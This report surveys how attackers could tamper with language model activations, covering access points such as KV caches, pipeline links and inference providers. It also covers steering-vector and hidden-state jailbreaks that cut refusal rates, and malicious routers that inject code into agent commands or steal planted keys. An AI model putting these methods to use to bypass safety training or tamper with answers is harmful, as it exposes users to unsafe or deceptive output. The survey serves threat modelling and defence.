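# Real-world settings in which attackers could tamper with language model activations

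## What are a model's activations, and who is in a position to change them?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It holds billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every user and question. To choose the next word, the model also computes many temporary numbers, called activations, that are specific to the text it has received. Most of them are discarded once the answer is finished.

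Most attacks on language models work through the input text, which the attacker words so that the model does what its developer trained it not to do. An attacker can instead tamper with the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights or the user's prompt. The model may then comply with a request it would normally refuse, or give a false answer to an honest question. Activation tampering takes little effort in a laboratory, where the researcher owns the machine. Elsewhere, an attacker first needs a way to access the activations.

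### One prompt, step by step

When a user asks "Can I take ibuprofen with aspirin?", the software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then looks up each token's row in a large table called the embedding matrix. Each row is a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, the vector has 4,096 numbers, according to Schmitt-Ulms's *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*.

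The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as two additions:

x = h + attention(h and the vectors of all earlier tokens)

h_next = x + feedforward(x)

The running vector h is the token's hidden state. Since each step only adds to it, researchers also call it the residual stream.

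Attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. The layer multiplies each token's hidden state by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token i with the key of every token j up to and including i, and turns the comparisons into shares that sum to one:

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_t exp(q_i · k_t / √d), with t running from 1 to i

Here d is the length of the key vector. Token i receives the sum of the values v_j, each multiplied by its share a_ij. Real layers do this in many separate attention heads in parallel. In the example, this is how the vector at the question mark gets some information about both drugs. The feed-forward step then processes each token separately.

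After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores to probabilities. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next token.

A new token needs only the keys and values of the tokens before it, so the software stores these in a key-value cache, or KV cache, and computes only the newest position instead of recomputing the whole text. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) divides this work into two phases. In the prompt phase, the model processes the whole prompt at once and fills the cache. In the generation phase, it produces the answer token by token, reading the cache at every step. The paper also introduced vLLM, now a widely used open-source serving engine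 (software that runs one model for many users at once).

### What a change to a hidden state does

An attacker with write access, meaning the ability to change activations as the model runs, replaces a hidden state h with

h' = h + δ

where δ can be any vector of the same length. If the attacker adds the same δ each time, it is a steering vector. Overwriting the state with some other vector v is the same operation with δ = v − h. Jenny, Dentan and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Surgery*, do a version of this: they copy in parts of the hidden states that the model computed for a harmless question almost identical to the harmful one, and the model often stops refusing.

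Adding a vector δ to a model's activations at one point can affect much of the computation that follows. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a paper on how language models represent uncertainty, formally describes the residual stream as the only channel through which a transformer's parts communicate across layers and positions, with a state after any layer equal to the starting embedding plus every update so far. A δ added after layer 10 becomes one more term in that sum, and every part from layer 11 onwards reads it. It also enters the keys and values those layers compute, so attention carries it to later tokens that were not modified directly. Modern models rescale the vector to a standard size before each step reads it, so the size of δ matters only relative to the size of h.

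Editing the prompt gives an attacker less control than editing activations. Text enters the model as rows of the embedding matrix, so a prompt writer can choose only among those vectors, and only at the input to the first layer. A prompt also tends to leave a record that a filter or an auditor can read. Editing the weights affects every request until someone reloads the original, and anyone who compares the running copy with the published file can see the difference. An activation edit can apply to a single request and leave both the prompt and the weight file unchanged.

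*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three-way split into input-space, latent-space and weight-space attacks. It describes latent and weight attacks as a direct threat when a model is open, leaked or available for customers to fine-tune. For closed models, it presents these attacks mainly as a test, because their success helps predict whether prompts that nobody has tried yet would succeed.

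Editing a model's weights can have the same effect as changing its activations directly. Adding a constant vector δ to the activations at one layer, for every token, is arithmetically the same as adding a bias term, a kind of weight that many recent models leave out. Anyone who can edit the model file can therefore build a steering vector into it permanently.

### Where the numbers sit

During a request, hidden states are in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU). For a model with 13 billion parameters on an NVIDIA A100 card with 40 GB, Kwon and colleagues report that weights take up about 65% of the memory and the KV cache close to 30%. Hidden states and other temporary results share the rest, and each lasts only until the next computation overwrites it. To change a hidden state, an attacker needs code running inside the serving process at the right moment, typically a hook, which is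 a function that the software calls between layers.

The KV cache gives an attacker more time because its entries stay in memory for the length of the answer and often longer. Engines keep the cache for common openings, such as a system prompt that thousands of requests share, so that later requests can reuse it. The cache is also large. In OPT, an open model with 13 billion parameters, one token takes 800 KB, and a request of 2,048 tokens can take 1.6 GB. Operators therefore have good reason to share entries between requests and to move them off the GPU.

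*KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how vLLM and SGLang, another open-source engine, lay out the cache. One large GPU buffer, divided into blocks, holds the cache entries of all current requests, and a table records which blocks each request may use. Ordinary bookkeeping code therefore separates one user's cache from another's, and it sometimes fails. In one vLLM bug, a request wrote its own keys and values into a block that it shared with another request. Both requests, and every later request with the same opening, then read the entry for "job" instead of the entry for "is". Other software writes into the cache on purpose. *InferScale* (2026), a system for personalised assistants, skips the prompt phase for a user's stored memories by inserting precomputed keys and values directly into the request's blocks.

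Activations also cross networks. A model too large for one machine is split into pipeline stages, which are groups of consecutive layers on separate machines, and each stage sends its hidden states to the next. Many operators now also run the prompt and generation phases on different machines because the two strain the hardware differently, so the KV cache has to be sent from one machine to the other. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes one such design with up to 1.4 times the throughput at 20% lower cost. vLLM's *Disaggregated Prefilling (experimental)* page documents nine types of connector for transferring the cache. One can work with a standalone server that holds the cache for several copies of the engine, and another moves entries to ordinary CPU memory.

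These links have little protection unless the operator adds it. vLLM's *Security* page describes all traffic between machines as insecure by default and recommends putting the machines on an isolated network. The PyTorch component that carries much of this traffic sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere without checks. Some of vLLM's own defaults are safer, such as a cache-transfer address that points to the local machine, but the PyTorch component can still accept connections on every network interface unless a firewall blocks them.

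The remaining place where activations could be changed is the link between a user's device and the cloud. In split inference, the device runs some of the model's layers and a server runs the rest, so the device sends out hidden states much as it sends text in an ordinary service. Hidden states are small enough to send. In Qwen3-8B, each token's hidden state is 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, or about 8 KB.

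### Who could reach them

Six kinds of party could reach some of these places. They differ in whether they can read activations, change them, or get the weights themselves.

| Position | Read access | Write access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference provider, or an intruder in control of its machines | Yes, at every layer | Yes, at every layer and in the cache | Yes |
| Caller of a serving feature | Only if the operator turns on a feature for it | Usually at the input only | No |
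| Publisher of a model file | No, once somebody else runs the model | Indirectly, through code or a computation graph that ships with it | Yes, the publisher supplies them |
| Another user of the same service | Hints at most, such as timing | Only through a shared cache | No |
| Party to a split computation | The hidden states that reach it | The hidden states it passes on | Its own layers only |
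| Attacker who induces hardware faults | No | Crude: flipped bits | No |

The usual terms for model access do not capture these differences. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts outside testers' access into black-box (queries and outputs), grey-box (some internals, such as input embeddings, hidden activations or log-probabilities) and white-box (everything, including gradients and fine-tuning). These categories suit testers, who want to see more of the model, but they are little help in describing tampering, because a party may be able to see every activation without being able to change any, or to flip bits in memory it cannot read.

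A provider has the most opportunity to change a model's activations. *TensorCommitments* (2026), a proposal for checking a provider's work, assumes an adversary who sees the hidden states and can alter weights, activations or prompts. Its examples are compromised serving machines, malicious fine-tuning and code injected into the inference software. It also mentions hardware glitches as a realistic source of disturbance in deep layers. An attacker can cause some hardware faults deliberately. Rowhammer, for example, flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows.

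A caller's access depends on which features the operator has enabled. Schmitt-Ulms describes a vLLM feature that saves hidden states to disk for training other models, which gives only read access. Prompt embeddings give write access at the input, before the first layer, because the caller supplies these vectors in place of text tokens. They are off by default in NVIDIA's Dynamo serving software, according to its *prompt embeddings* documentation.

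Another user of the same service can reach a model's activations only through what the service shares between users. *HijackKV* (2026) presents an attack on systems that reuse cached blocks even when the text appears at a different place in the prompt, rather than only when prompts begin with the same text. *LLMs in Cloud* lists an attack that reads information rather than changing it, inferring the value and position of tokens from the timing of cache accesses.

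The table leaves out people who run an open model on their own computers. They have full access to the model, and much of the research treats them as the attacker. Jenny and colleagues name local workstations, self-hosted servers and customised inference software as their settings. In these cases the attack defeats the developer's safeguard, and the victims are whoever is harmed by the model's answers. When the attacker is a dishonest provider or a hostile fellow user, the victim is instead the person who asked about aspirin and trusts the reply.

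### Three questions for any such attack

Research papers often assume that an attacker can already change a model's activations, without explaining how. *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (2025) is unusually clear about the access it assumes. Its attacker can read and replace hidden states, which ordinary interfaces to closed models do not allow, so the threat is a compromised or researcher-controlled pipeline rather than a remote user. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks on AI systems with a survey of 271 industry practitioners. Every attack setting occurred somewhere in practice, but the research often gave attackers information that they would seldom have in real settings. An attack should therefore not be dismissed just because it requires unusual access,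 but somebody has to show how an attacker would get that access.

Someone able to tamper with a model's activations often has an easier way to reach the same goal. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) checks published "real-world" attacks for such simpler alternatives. According to vLLM's documentation, an endpoint that updates the model's weights needs no API key, even when the operator has set one, so an intruder who can reach it has little need to compute a change to the activations. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* entry describes a flaw in vLLM's cache-transfer service that could let an attacker run code on the server. Exploiting it required an exposed or badly segmented network and a niche configuration, but anyone who met those conditions would have gained far more control than corrupting the cache would give. Someone with a copy of an open model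 can retrain it. Che and colleagues needed at most 16 steps of fine-tuning to undo state-of-the-art methods for removing dangerous knowledge.

An attacker who could change the system prompt or weights may still do the extra work of tampering with activations to avoid detection. A changed system prompt can show up in a log, and changed weights can fail a comparison with the original. The possibility of avoiding these checks is the best reason to take activation tampering seriously where simpler attacks exist.

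**Has anyone seen the attack outside research?** *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* has a separate category for attacks that academics carried out without malice, sometimes against real products. These show that an attack can work, but not who would want to carry it out. Accidental bugs are weaker evidence about attackers, but they do show how the software can fail. Cheong and colleagues collected 29 past bugs in how vLLM and SGLang manage the KV cache and found 8 new ones. The bugs could corrupt outputs or break the separation between requests without crashing the system. They came from mistakes in the engine's own bookkeeping and could occur without an attacker. It is much harder to establish whether an outsider could trigger one on purpose, with a chosen effect.

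## How far does control of activations change what a model says?

In the most extreme published result, an attacker who controls the hidden state of a single token can dictate roughly the next hundred tokens of output. Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, tested small open models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Most tests used one random string of tokens as the prompt and another as the desired continuation. An optimiser used the model's gradients, which measure how each internal number affects the output, to find a change δ to the hidden states of the first few tokens. Fort applied this change just after the embedding matrix, before the first layer.

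Fort then asked how long the continuation could get before the share of correct tokens fell to half. That length grew in proportion to the number of tokens under attack:

t_max = κ · a

Here a is the number of tokens whose hidden states the attacker controls, and κ is the number of output tokens the attacker can control with each one. For Pythia-1.4B, κ was about 119, though a table in the same paper gives 128. Since the cut-off is one half, a good part of a continuation that long is still wrong.

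Fort explains κ by counting bits. In Pythia-70M, a hidden state is 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes a little under 16 bits, so one hidden state could in principle determine about 525 output tokens. In the experiments it determined 24, so the attacker used about 22 bits of hidden state for each bit of output. This ratio was between 15 and 29 in seven of the eight models. An attacker who could change only the prompt text had to replace about eight tokens to force one output token from Pythia-70M.

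Fort did not test harmful requests, and the models are tiny by current standards. Each δ was also made for one prompt. When a single δ had to produce a different chosen continuation for each of eight prompts, the number of tokens it could control fell from 124 to 17.

### One vector for every request

Someone who only wants a model to stop refusing does not need to control its exact wording, so a cruder change may be enough. *Trojan Activation Attack* (Wang and Shu, 2024), first circulated in 2023, is an early example. Wang and Shu paired safe answers with unsafe ones from a "teacher" model that had little or no safety training, and averaged the difference in activations over many prompts. They then added a scaled copy of this average at one middle layer, using the same steering vector for every request.

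On AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions, the attack cut refusals by Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, from 81.92% to 1.73%. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused 48.27%, down from 75.58%. An older text-only attack, which appends an optimised string of tokens to the prompt, was more effective on Llama-2 than write access to its activations, cutting refusals to 16%.

Wang and Shu also tried to make the models untruthful, which matters more to the person asking about aspirin. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the share of Llama-2's answers that were both true and informative fell from 65.48% to 55.32%. The change in toxicity was much larger, with the share of toxic replies to provocative prompts rising from 2.71% to 83%.

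*Amnesia* (Raza, Matyunin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs even less preparation. The attacker decodes each layer's attention output into words and finds the layer where words about law and security appear. The attacker then runs the model on a few such keywords, records the attention values at that layer, and subtracts a scaled copy from the values at a slightly earlier layer. On 390 questions that a chat model ought to handle carefully or refuse, the attack raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's non-refusal rate from 53.6% to 92.1%. The best single layer gave 81.5%, so the 92.1% seems to include every question for which the attack worked at any of three layers. The paper reports 86.3% on AdvBench for both Llama-2 and Llama-3, which may be a copying error.

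The results on Qwen-7B, which is from a different model family, are weak. Without an attack, 45.5% of its responses were non-refusals. Attacking each of four layers separately gave rates between 30.6% and 48.5%, and most of these attacks did no better than no attack. Raza and colleagues reach 64.9% only by counting a prompt as a success if any of the four attempts got an answer.

### A change computed for each request

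*Latent Fusion Jailbreak* tailors the change to the request. A second language model rewrites the harmful request as a harmless one with the same grammar and level of detail. The attack runs the target model on both, uses gradients to find the layers and tokens where the hidden states most affect refusal, and mixes the two runs there:

h' = (1 − α) · h_harmful + α · h_harmless

Ten gradient steps set a separate α between 0 and 1 for each layer. The edits happen only in the prompt phase, but their effects stay in the KV cache.

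Across four test sets and five open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the attack succeeded 94.13% of the time on average, against 19.86% for simply asking. The average dropped to 27.45% when an unrelated harmless request was mixed in. The attacker also controls how the software picks tokens, and blocks stock refusal phrases at the start of the answer. Without that filter, the success rate was 86.72%. AdvPrompter, the best attack that only adds text to the prompt, reached 89.59% on the same tests, less than five points below the attack with write access. The paper warns against reading this as a ranking because the attackers had different access.

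Jenny and colleagues tested a much newer model, Llama-4-Scout. They changed activations only at the last token of the prompt, replacing the values at each layer that differed most from those of a hand-written harmless twin prompt with the twin's values. They got usable answers to 32.8% of AdvBench prompts, compared with 7.1% without the attack. This comparison slightly overstates the attack's effect, because the baseline uses one answer per prompt and the attack's score uses the best of 32 settings. More effort also raised success considerably, from 39.8% to 69.1% on cyberattack requests when they tried up to three twin prompts for each.

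### Who decides that an attack worked

It would be a mistake to read 94% and 33% as the strengths of two attacks. The models differ, and so do the judges.

The loosest way to measure an attack's success is to search each answer for phrases such as "I cannot help with that" and count any answer without them as a success. Wang and Shu did this on AdvBench, as did Raza and colleagues in most of their tests. On 159 prompts from HarmBench, another standard set of harmful requests, this method gives Llama-2 a success rate of 53.5% without an attack and 95.6% with the attack at the best of three layers. Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier, labeled 112 of the 159 answers unsafe at the best layer, or about 70%.

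Raza and colleagues also had GPT-4o label answers to the 390 questions. It judged 33.3% of the malware answers unsafe, while phrase matching had counted 90% as non-refusals. For illegal activity, it judged 60% unsafe, while phrase matching had counted only 30% as non-refusals. An answer can be unsafe and still contain a refusal phrase, but a gap that wide suggests that the two tests used different settings, so the category figures deserve little weight.

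*Latent Fusion Jailbreak* uses DeepSeek-V3 as its judge, with instructions to count only explicit, actionable help. The judge's labels matched human labels on 96 of 100 sampled answers, which is decent support for the headline figure. The bigger problem is that the paper reports an average without results for each model. That average includes Vicuna and Guanaco, older 7-billion-parameter models, so a reader cannot tell how well Llama-3-70B resisted. Jenny and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 too often accepted vague answers as useful, so they used it for filtering and ranking and read the top three answers for each prompt themselves. Their check is the most demanding of the group and was applied to the most recent model.

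### Damage to the answers

Changing hidden states too much degrades the text. Raza and colleagues measured this by increasing the strength of their change at one layer of Llama-2. At the weakest setting, 62.31% of prompts got a non-refusal, and none of the answers repeated in a loop. At the strongest, 96.15% got a non-refusal, but the answers to 29.23% of all prompts looped, leaving 66.92% with a non-refusal that didn't loop. At a middle setting, 80.51% got a non-refusal that didn't loop.

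At that middle setting, the model kept its general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, went from 46.47% to 46.77%. On a summarisation task, perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model, rose from about 57 to 66, so the writing got somewhat worse, though its overlap with reference summaries hardly changed.

The other papers provide less evidence. *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* reports a low perplexity of 2.8 for its answers, but gives no figure for the same models without the attack. Wang and Shu concede that some of the harmful output was of little use, such as poor code for writing spam. In Jenny and colleagues' experiments, copying too many numbers from the harmless twin made the model answer the harmless question instead.

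### Preparing an attack and delivering it

All five attacks need a copy of a model at some point, but attackers can do much of the work on their own machines. Only delivery has to happen inside the system under attack.

| Attack | To prepare it | To deliver it |
|---|---|---|
| Fort | Weights and gradients, for each prompt and target text | Add a vector to the first tokens' hidden states, before the first layer |
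| Wang and Shu | Ordinary runs of the model, answers from a teacher model, trials of different strengths | Add one fixed vector at one layer |
| Raza and colleagues | Ordinary runs on a few keywords, inspection of each layer's attention output, trials of strengths | Subtract one fixed quantity from the attention values at one layer |
| *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* | Weights and gradients for each request, plus a harmless counterpart | Read and replace hidden states at several layers, and filter the tokens the model picks |
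| Jenny and colleagues | Ordinary runs on a hand-written twin, up to 32 settings, manual reading | Read and overwrite the last prompt token's hidden state, layer by layer |

An attacker applies a fixed vector with a single addition or subtraction, regardless of the request's content, and needs no gradients or further look at the weights. Preparing the vector is also fairly quick, though Wang and Shu give conflicting times. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they report about an hour and a half in their text and about four and a half minutes in their table.

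The tailored attacks require an attacker to do much more inside the running system, because the change at each layer depends on the effects of earlier changes. An attacker who had identical weights and knew the prompt could compute all the changes beforehand and replay them as plain additions, but the details would have to match closely. In one test, *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* measured the changes for all layers from unedited runs and added them in a single run, without adjusting later changes for earlier ones. Success fell from 94.13% to 36.08%.

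Claims that these attacks are realistic mostly rest on how little preparation they need. Raza and colleagues call their attack highly practical because it needs no training, yet their threat model gives the attacker full access to the model's parameters and its residual stream. Wang and Shu defend their scenario by arguing that fine-tuning costs too much for the attacker, and Jenny and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot fine-tune. That argument looks weak, since 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough for Che and colleagues. Jenny and colleagues also used a cluster with four A100 GPUs for close to ten minutes per prompt, or about 84 hours for all of AdvBench. Someone with that hardware could often do some light retraining.

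*Latent Fusion Jailbreak* describes most carefully how an attacker could gain access to the activations. Besides a compromised or researcher-run pipeline, it names a service that lets customers install untrusted hooks. Jenny and colleagues consider self-hosted settings, where the person with the hook usually controls the whole model anyway. In Wang and Shu's scenario, the attacker publishes the altered model through an API or a model-sharing site, so the victims are strangers who use it in good faith.

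Fort makes the strongest case that an outsider could tamper with activations. Some retrieval systems pass documents to the model as vectors, so whoever controls the retrieval pipeline can set those vectors directly. Fort also applies the argument to models that accept images, but it is weaker there because the user chooses only the pixels. An encoder turns them into vectors, so the user cannot freely choose the change δ to the activations.

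### An attacker who has only the parent model

Suppose a clinic runs a chatbot on its own fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and an attacker can add a vector to the hidden states at one layer but cannot read the clinic's weights. The attacker can download the public parent model, compute a steering vector on it and add that vector to the clinic's model. The vector will fit because fine-tuning normally leaves the number of dimensions in the hidden states unchanged, but the attacker would have to test whether it still steers the model in a useful direction.

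None of these papers settles whether the attacks transfer between models. Jenny and colleagues leave that question to future work, and *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* lists closed systems as untested. Raza and colleagues recomputed their vector for every model. The same layers worked in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, but the relevant signal in Qwen-7B appeared several layers later. Jenny and colleagues also needed quite different settings for Mistral-7B than for Llama-4-Scout. These comparisons are between separately trained models, though, and a model and its fine-tuned version should be much more alike.

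Wang and Shu's paper is poor evidence that a vector transfers between models, although it initially seems closer to the clinic's case. They name the base version of Llama-2-7B as a teacher for its chat version, and their formula subtracts one model's activations from the other's, which would make sense only if the two models used their hidden states in much the same way. Elsewhere, however, they describe the teacher as only writing the unsafe text. Two of their other teachers, Llama-2-13B and Falcon-7B, also have hidden states of a different length from those of the 7B target models, so no subtraction across models can have taken place with those teachers.

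A fixed vector is more likely to work for this attacker. It already has to work on hundreds of different prompts, so it tolerates some variation in the hidden states. The tailored attacks look more fragile, since *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* lost much of its success from a mismatch inside a single model. The attacker can also retry with other strengths if the clinic's chatbot shows its replies, but looping or garbled answers might alert someone.

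The missing experiment would take few resources. Researchers could compute a vector on a public model, add it to several public fine-tuned versions, and compare its effect on each with that of a vector computed directly on that version. Until someone runs this test, a clinic should not count on private weights to protect it from an attacker who knows the parent model.

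## What would a dishonest or compromised inference provider gain from altering activations?

Many organisations use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, through an inference provider, a company that runs the models on its own machines and charges by the token. Some buy through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which gives them one account for many providers and passes each request to one of them. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) tested 165 of the models on OpenRouter and found 53 providers serving them.

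The customer sends a model's name and a prompt, and receives text and a few details such as a token count. Many services do not return token probabilities. The provider chooses which weights to load, what text to place before the prompt, how to pick each token and how to process the answer before returning it. It also chooses the quantisation, which is the number of bits used to store each weight. Fewer bits make the model cheaper to run but somewhat less faithful to the original.

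Unlike the attacker on the clinic's chatbot, a provider can therefore compute a steering vector on the exact model it serves and test the vector as often as it likes. It also has simpler ways to change an answer.

### Simpler ways to the same result

Suppose a provider wants its model to recommend one brand of painkiller to users who ask about aspirin. It can put an instruction in a hidden system prompt, fine-tune the model, send the request to a different model, or edit the finished answer. The dominance argument against activation tampering is that the provider has no reason to alter the activations if one of these methods works at least as well as a steering vector in every respect.

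Researchers who design checks on inference providers take seriously the methods of cheating that are simpler than altering activations. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a way to audit proprietary AI services, and its checks on answers target model substitution and fabricated outputs. *TensorCommitments* considers attackers who can alter activations, but also those who only change the prompt or edit the answer afterwards.

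A provider that wants a model without refusals has even less work to do, because it can download one. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted over 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a large public site for model files, with "abliterated" in their names. The word means that someone has edited the model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse. Users have downloaded some of these models millions of times.

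Simpler methods also make more financial sense for a dishonest provider. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proving which model produced an answer, points out that substitution saves the provider money, and that nobody can detect it from the visible text alone if the provider does it rarely enough. A steering vector saves no money, because the provider still runs the whole model and does a little extra arithmetic. A provider would need some other motive to use one, such as advertising, politics or government pressure.

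### What a change to activations adds

Activation tampering leaves no changed weight file and appears to cost the provider little. The provider can also target one user and switch the tampering on and off. Because it handles every request separately, it could do the same by swapping the model, adding a prompt or editing the answer, though these methods differ from activation tampering in other ways.

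| Method | Changed weights to find | Extra input tokens | Extra computing cost | Control over wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different or retrained model | Yes | No | None at run time, and a smaller model saves money | Loose |
| Hidden system prompt | No | Yes | Small | Loose |
| Edited answer | No | No | Almost none for a fixed replacement, but free rewriting needs a second model | Exact |
| Steering vector | No | No | One vector addition per token | Loose |

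A provider that alters activations can leave the model's weight file unchanged, but this has limited benefit. Customers never see the provider's files, so an unchanged one doesn't reassure them. It would matter to an employee or auditor, but that person could still find the code that adds the steering vector and the vector itself, which the provider has to store somewhere in a much smaller file.

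A more practical difference is that a hidden system prompt adds input tokens, while a steering vector does not. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes research by Heyman and Vandeputte, who trained changes to activations that approximate the effects of a prompt. *AgentProv* (2026), a paper on auditing model providers, compared the input token counts reported by nine OpenRouter endpoints with the number of tokens its researchers had sent. (An endpoint is one provider's address for one model.) Five endpoints reported extra tokens, which suggests that they had added hidden system prompts. But the provider reports the token count itself, so a careful, dishonest provider could subtract the hidden prompt from the total.

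Editing the answer matches the steering vector on both points and gives exact control over the words, which a fixed vector does not. The vector is better at changing the slant or tone of long, free-form answers, where simple word replacement would not be enough and a second model would add cost and delay. Its results are uncertain, though, since Wang and Shu's vector made Llama-2 only somewhat less truthful.

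So the dominance argument holds for most dishonest providers, except one that wants to bias open-ended answers for selected customers and expects somebody to inspect its weights and prompts but not its serving code. This case is rare today because almost no customers can inspect any of the three. It would become more common if providers began to prove which weights they run without also proving what happens to the hidden states during inference.

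### An intruder in one part of the service

An intruder who takes over the whole server is in the same position as the provider but has to hide from the provider's staff. A hook that exists only in the memory of the running process does not appear in the staff's prompt logs or in a comparison of weight files, and it lasts until someone restarts the server. This concealment therefore matters much more to an intruder than to a dishonest provider, who gains little from it.

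An intruder might also control only one component. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) studies this case with a diffusion language model, which begins with a blank answer and fills it in over several passes. The intruder's code can read the hidden states, add changes of limited size, and watch the probabilities that the model gives to possible answers on the way. It cannot see the weights, compute gradients or train anything. The attack uses questions that mention two demographic groups but give no reason to choose between them, so the model should decline to choose. The paper measures the bias as

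g = (share of answers that pick the target group) − (share that pick the other group)

The attack adjusts the strength of its change using the probabilities it measures during the run. The paper compares this with a version that uses the same direction at the same places but with a fixed strength. The provider could also reverse the attack's sign to reduce bias, so the hooks that give the intruder access also have a legitimate use.

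The dominance argument is weaker here, since an intruder without the weights cannot fine-tune the model. But it is unclear how often an intruder could alter activations without also having the weights. In ordinary serving software, code that can hook a layer runs in the same process as the weights and can usually read them too. This limited access is more plausible if the intruder has taken over a separate control service that is only allowed to send steering vectors to the model.

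Someone could also influence the vector without entering the server. People often compute a steering vector, as Wang and Shu do, by averaging differences over pairs of example texts. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) describes an attacker who contributes to a shared collection of such pairs. The attacker replaces a few words in the examples, using gradients to choose them. Each replacement moves the average only slightly, but together they turn a vector meant for, say, bullet-point formatting into one that also weakens refusals. A provider that used this collection would tamper with its own model without knowing it. This is a supply-chain attack, and the provider can avoid it by writing its own example texts.

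The text going in and out of a model is often an easier target than its activations. In March 2026, attackers got malicious code into the request pipeline of LiteLLM, widely used routing software, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. The code could access every request and response the affected systems handled. An intruder with that access can read and rewrite a conversation without knowing anything about hidden states.

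### Routers that tamper with text

The best direct evidence of tampering comes from routers, services that sit between a customer and the companies running the models. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) studied 428 routers. They bought access to 28 from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They focused mainly on agents, programs in which a language model issues commands for a computer to carry out. They also planted bait, including login keys for Amazon's cloud service that alert their owner when used.

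One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into the model's commands. Seventeen routers touched the bait keys, and one took cryptocurrency using a private key the researchers had planted. Two routers had ways to avoid being caught. According to Help Net Security, one began making changes only after 50 requests, and the other targeted sessions in which the agent ran commands without asking the user. A customer's short test could easily have missed both.

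Nine of the 428 routers is about 2%, but this is not an estimate for the whole market because most of the sample came from free services shared in public communities, where a large company would rarely look for a provider. Liu and colleagues also showed how a harmless router could become a security risk. They set up poorly secured routers as decoys, which other services began to use. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials in 440 coding sessions, 401 of which were running without human approval.

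None of these routers could alter activations directly, because they send and receive only text and have no access to the memory that holds the hidden states. A router can change the prompt, but this can lead only to activations that some text could have produced. It could go further if the provider behind it accepted prompt embeddings, or if the router secretly ran its own model, which would make it an inference provider too.

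The routers' owners had little reason to alter activations. An attacker who wants an agent to install a malicious package needs the answer to contain one exact command. Replacing the correct command in the text with the malicious one does this every time, whereas a steering vector would only make some commands more likely. Replacing the text also works without knowing which model wrote the answer.

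### Models that do not match their names

There is more evidence of model substitution than of code injection, but the evidence of substitution is harder to interpret. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to closed models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell it. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. Individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of the services.

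Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints from three of the shadow services, chosen partly for their popularity. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Another three differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through all the shadow services tested, a drop large enough that it could seriously mislead a medical researcher. They note that a failed fingerprint test is evidence that the provider substituted another model, but doesn't prove it or establish what the operator intended.

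Open-weight models have a similar problem. Bruckner cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models gave answers that did not fit Meta's published weights. Bruckner's own test repeatedly asks a model, in four languages, for a random number, colour or city. Models' answers are biased in distinctive ways. Qwen3-Max, for example, chose 42 every time when asked in English for a number from 1 to 100. The test compared how often each answer came up for 34 pairs of providers offering the same model. In ten pairs, the two providers' answer frequencies differed more than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models.

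These ten pairs may have innocent explanations, and Bruckner lists updated weights, permitted quantisation and caching. GPT-4 gave noticeably different answers through Microsoft's Azure and through OpenAI directly, which seems unlikely to be a case of substituting a cheaper model. Some providers also announce their changes. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for detecting substitution, identified endpoints that served 4-bit weights or documented that they add their own system prompt. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of model providers, penalises differences that a provider doesn't disclose, but not quantisation stated in the product's name.

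Hidden prompts also complicate the count. In the tests for *AgentProv*, Gao and colleagues' method rejected all five endpoints that seemed to have a hidden prompt, even though they may have been running the correct model. Some of the 11 Llama endpoints could therefore have had the right weights and an extra instruction. A steering vector could also cause an endpoint with the right weights to be rejected. Text-based tests can show that answers differ from a reference but not why, and a vector applied only to selected users would probably not affect the answers an auditor receives. Checks that record activations would reveal more, but they need the provider's cooperation, as *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) notes.

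### Has any provider tampered with activations?

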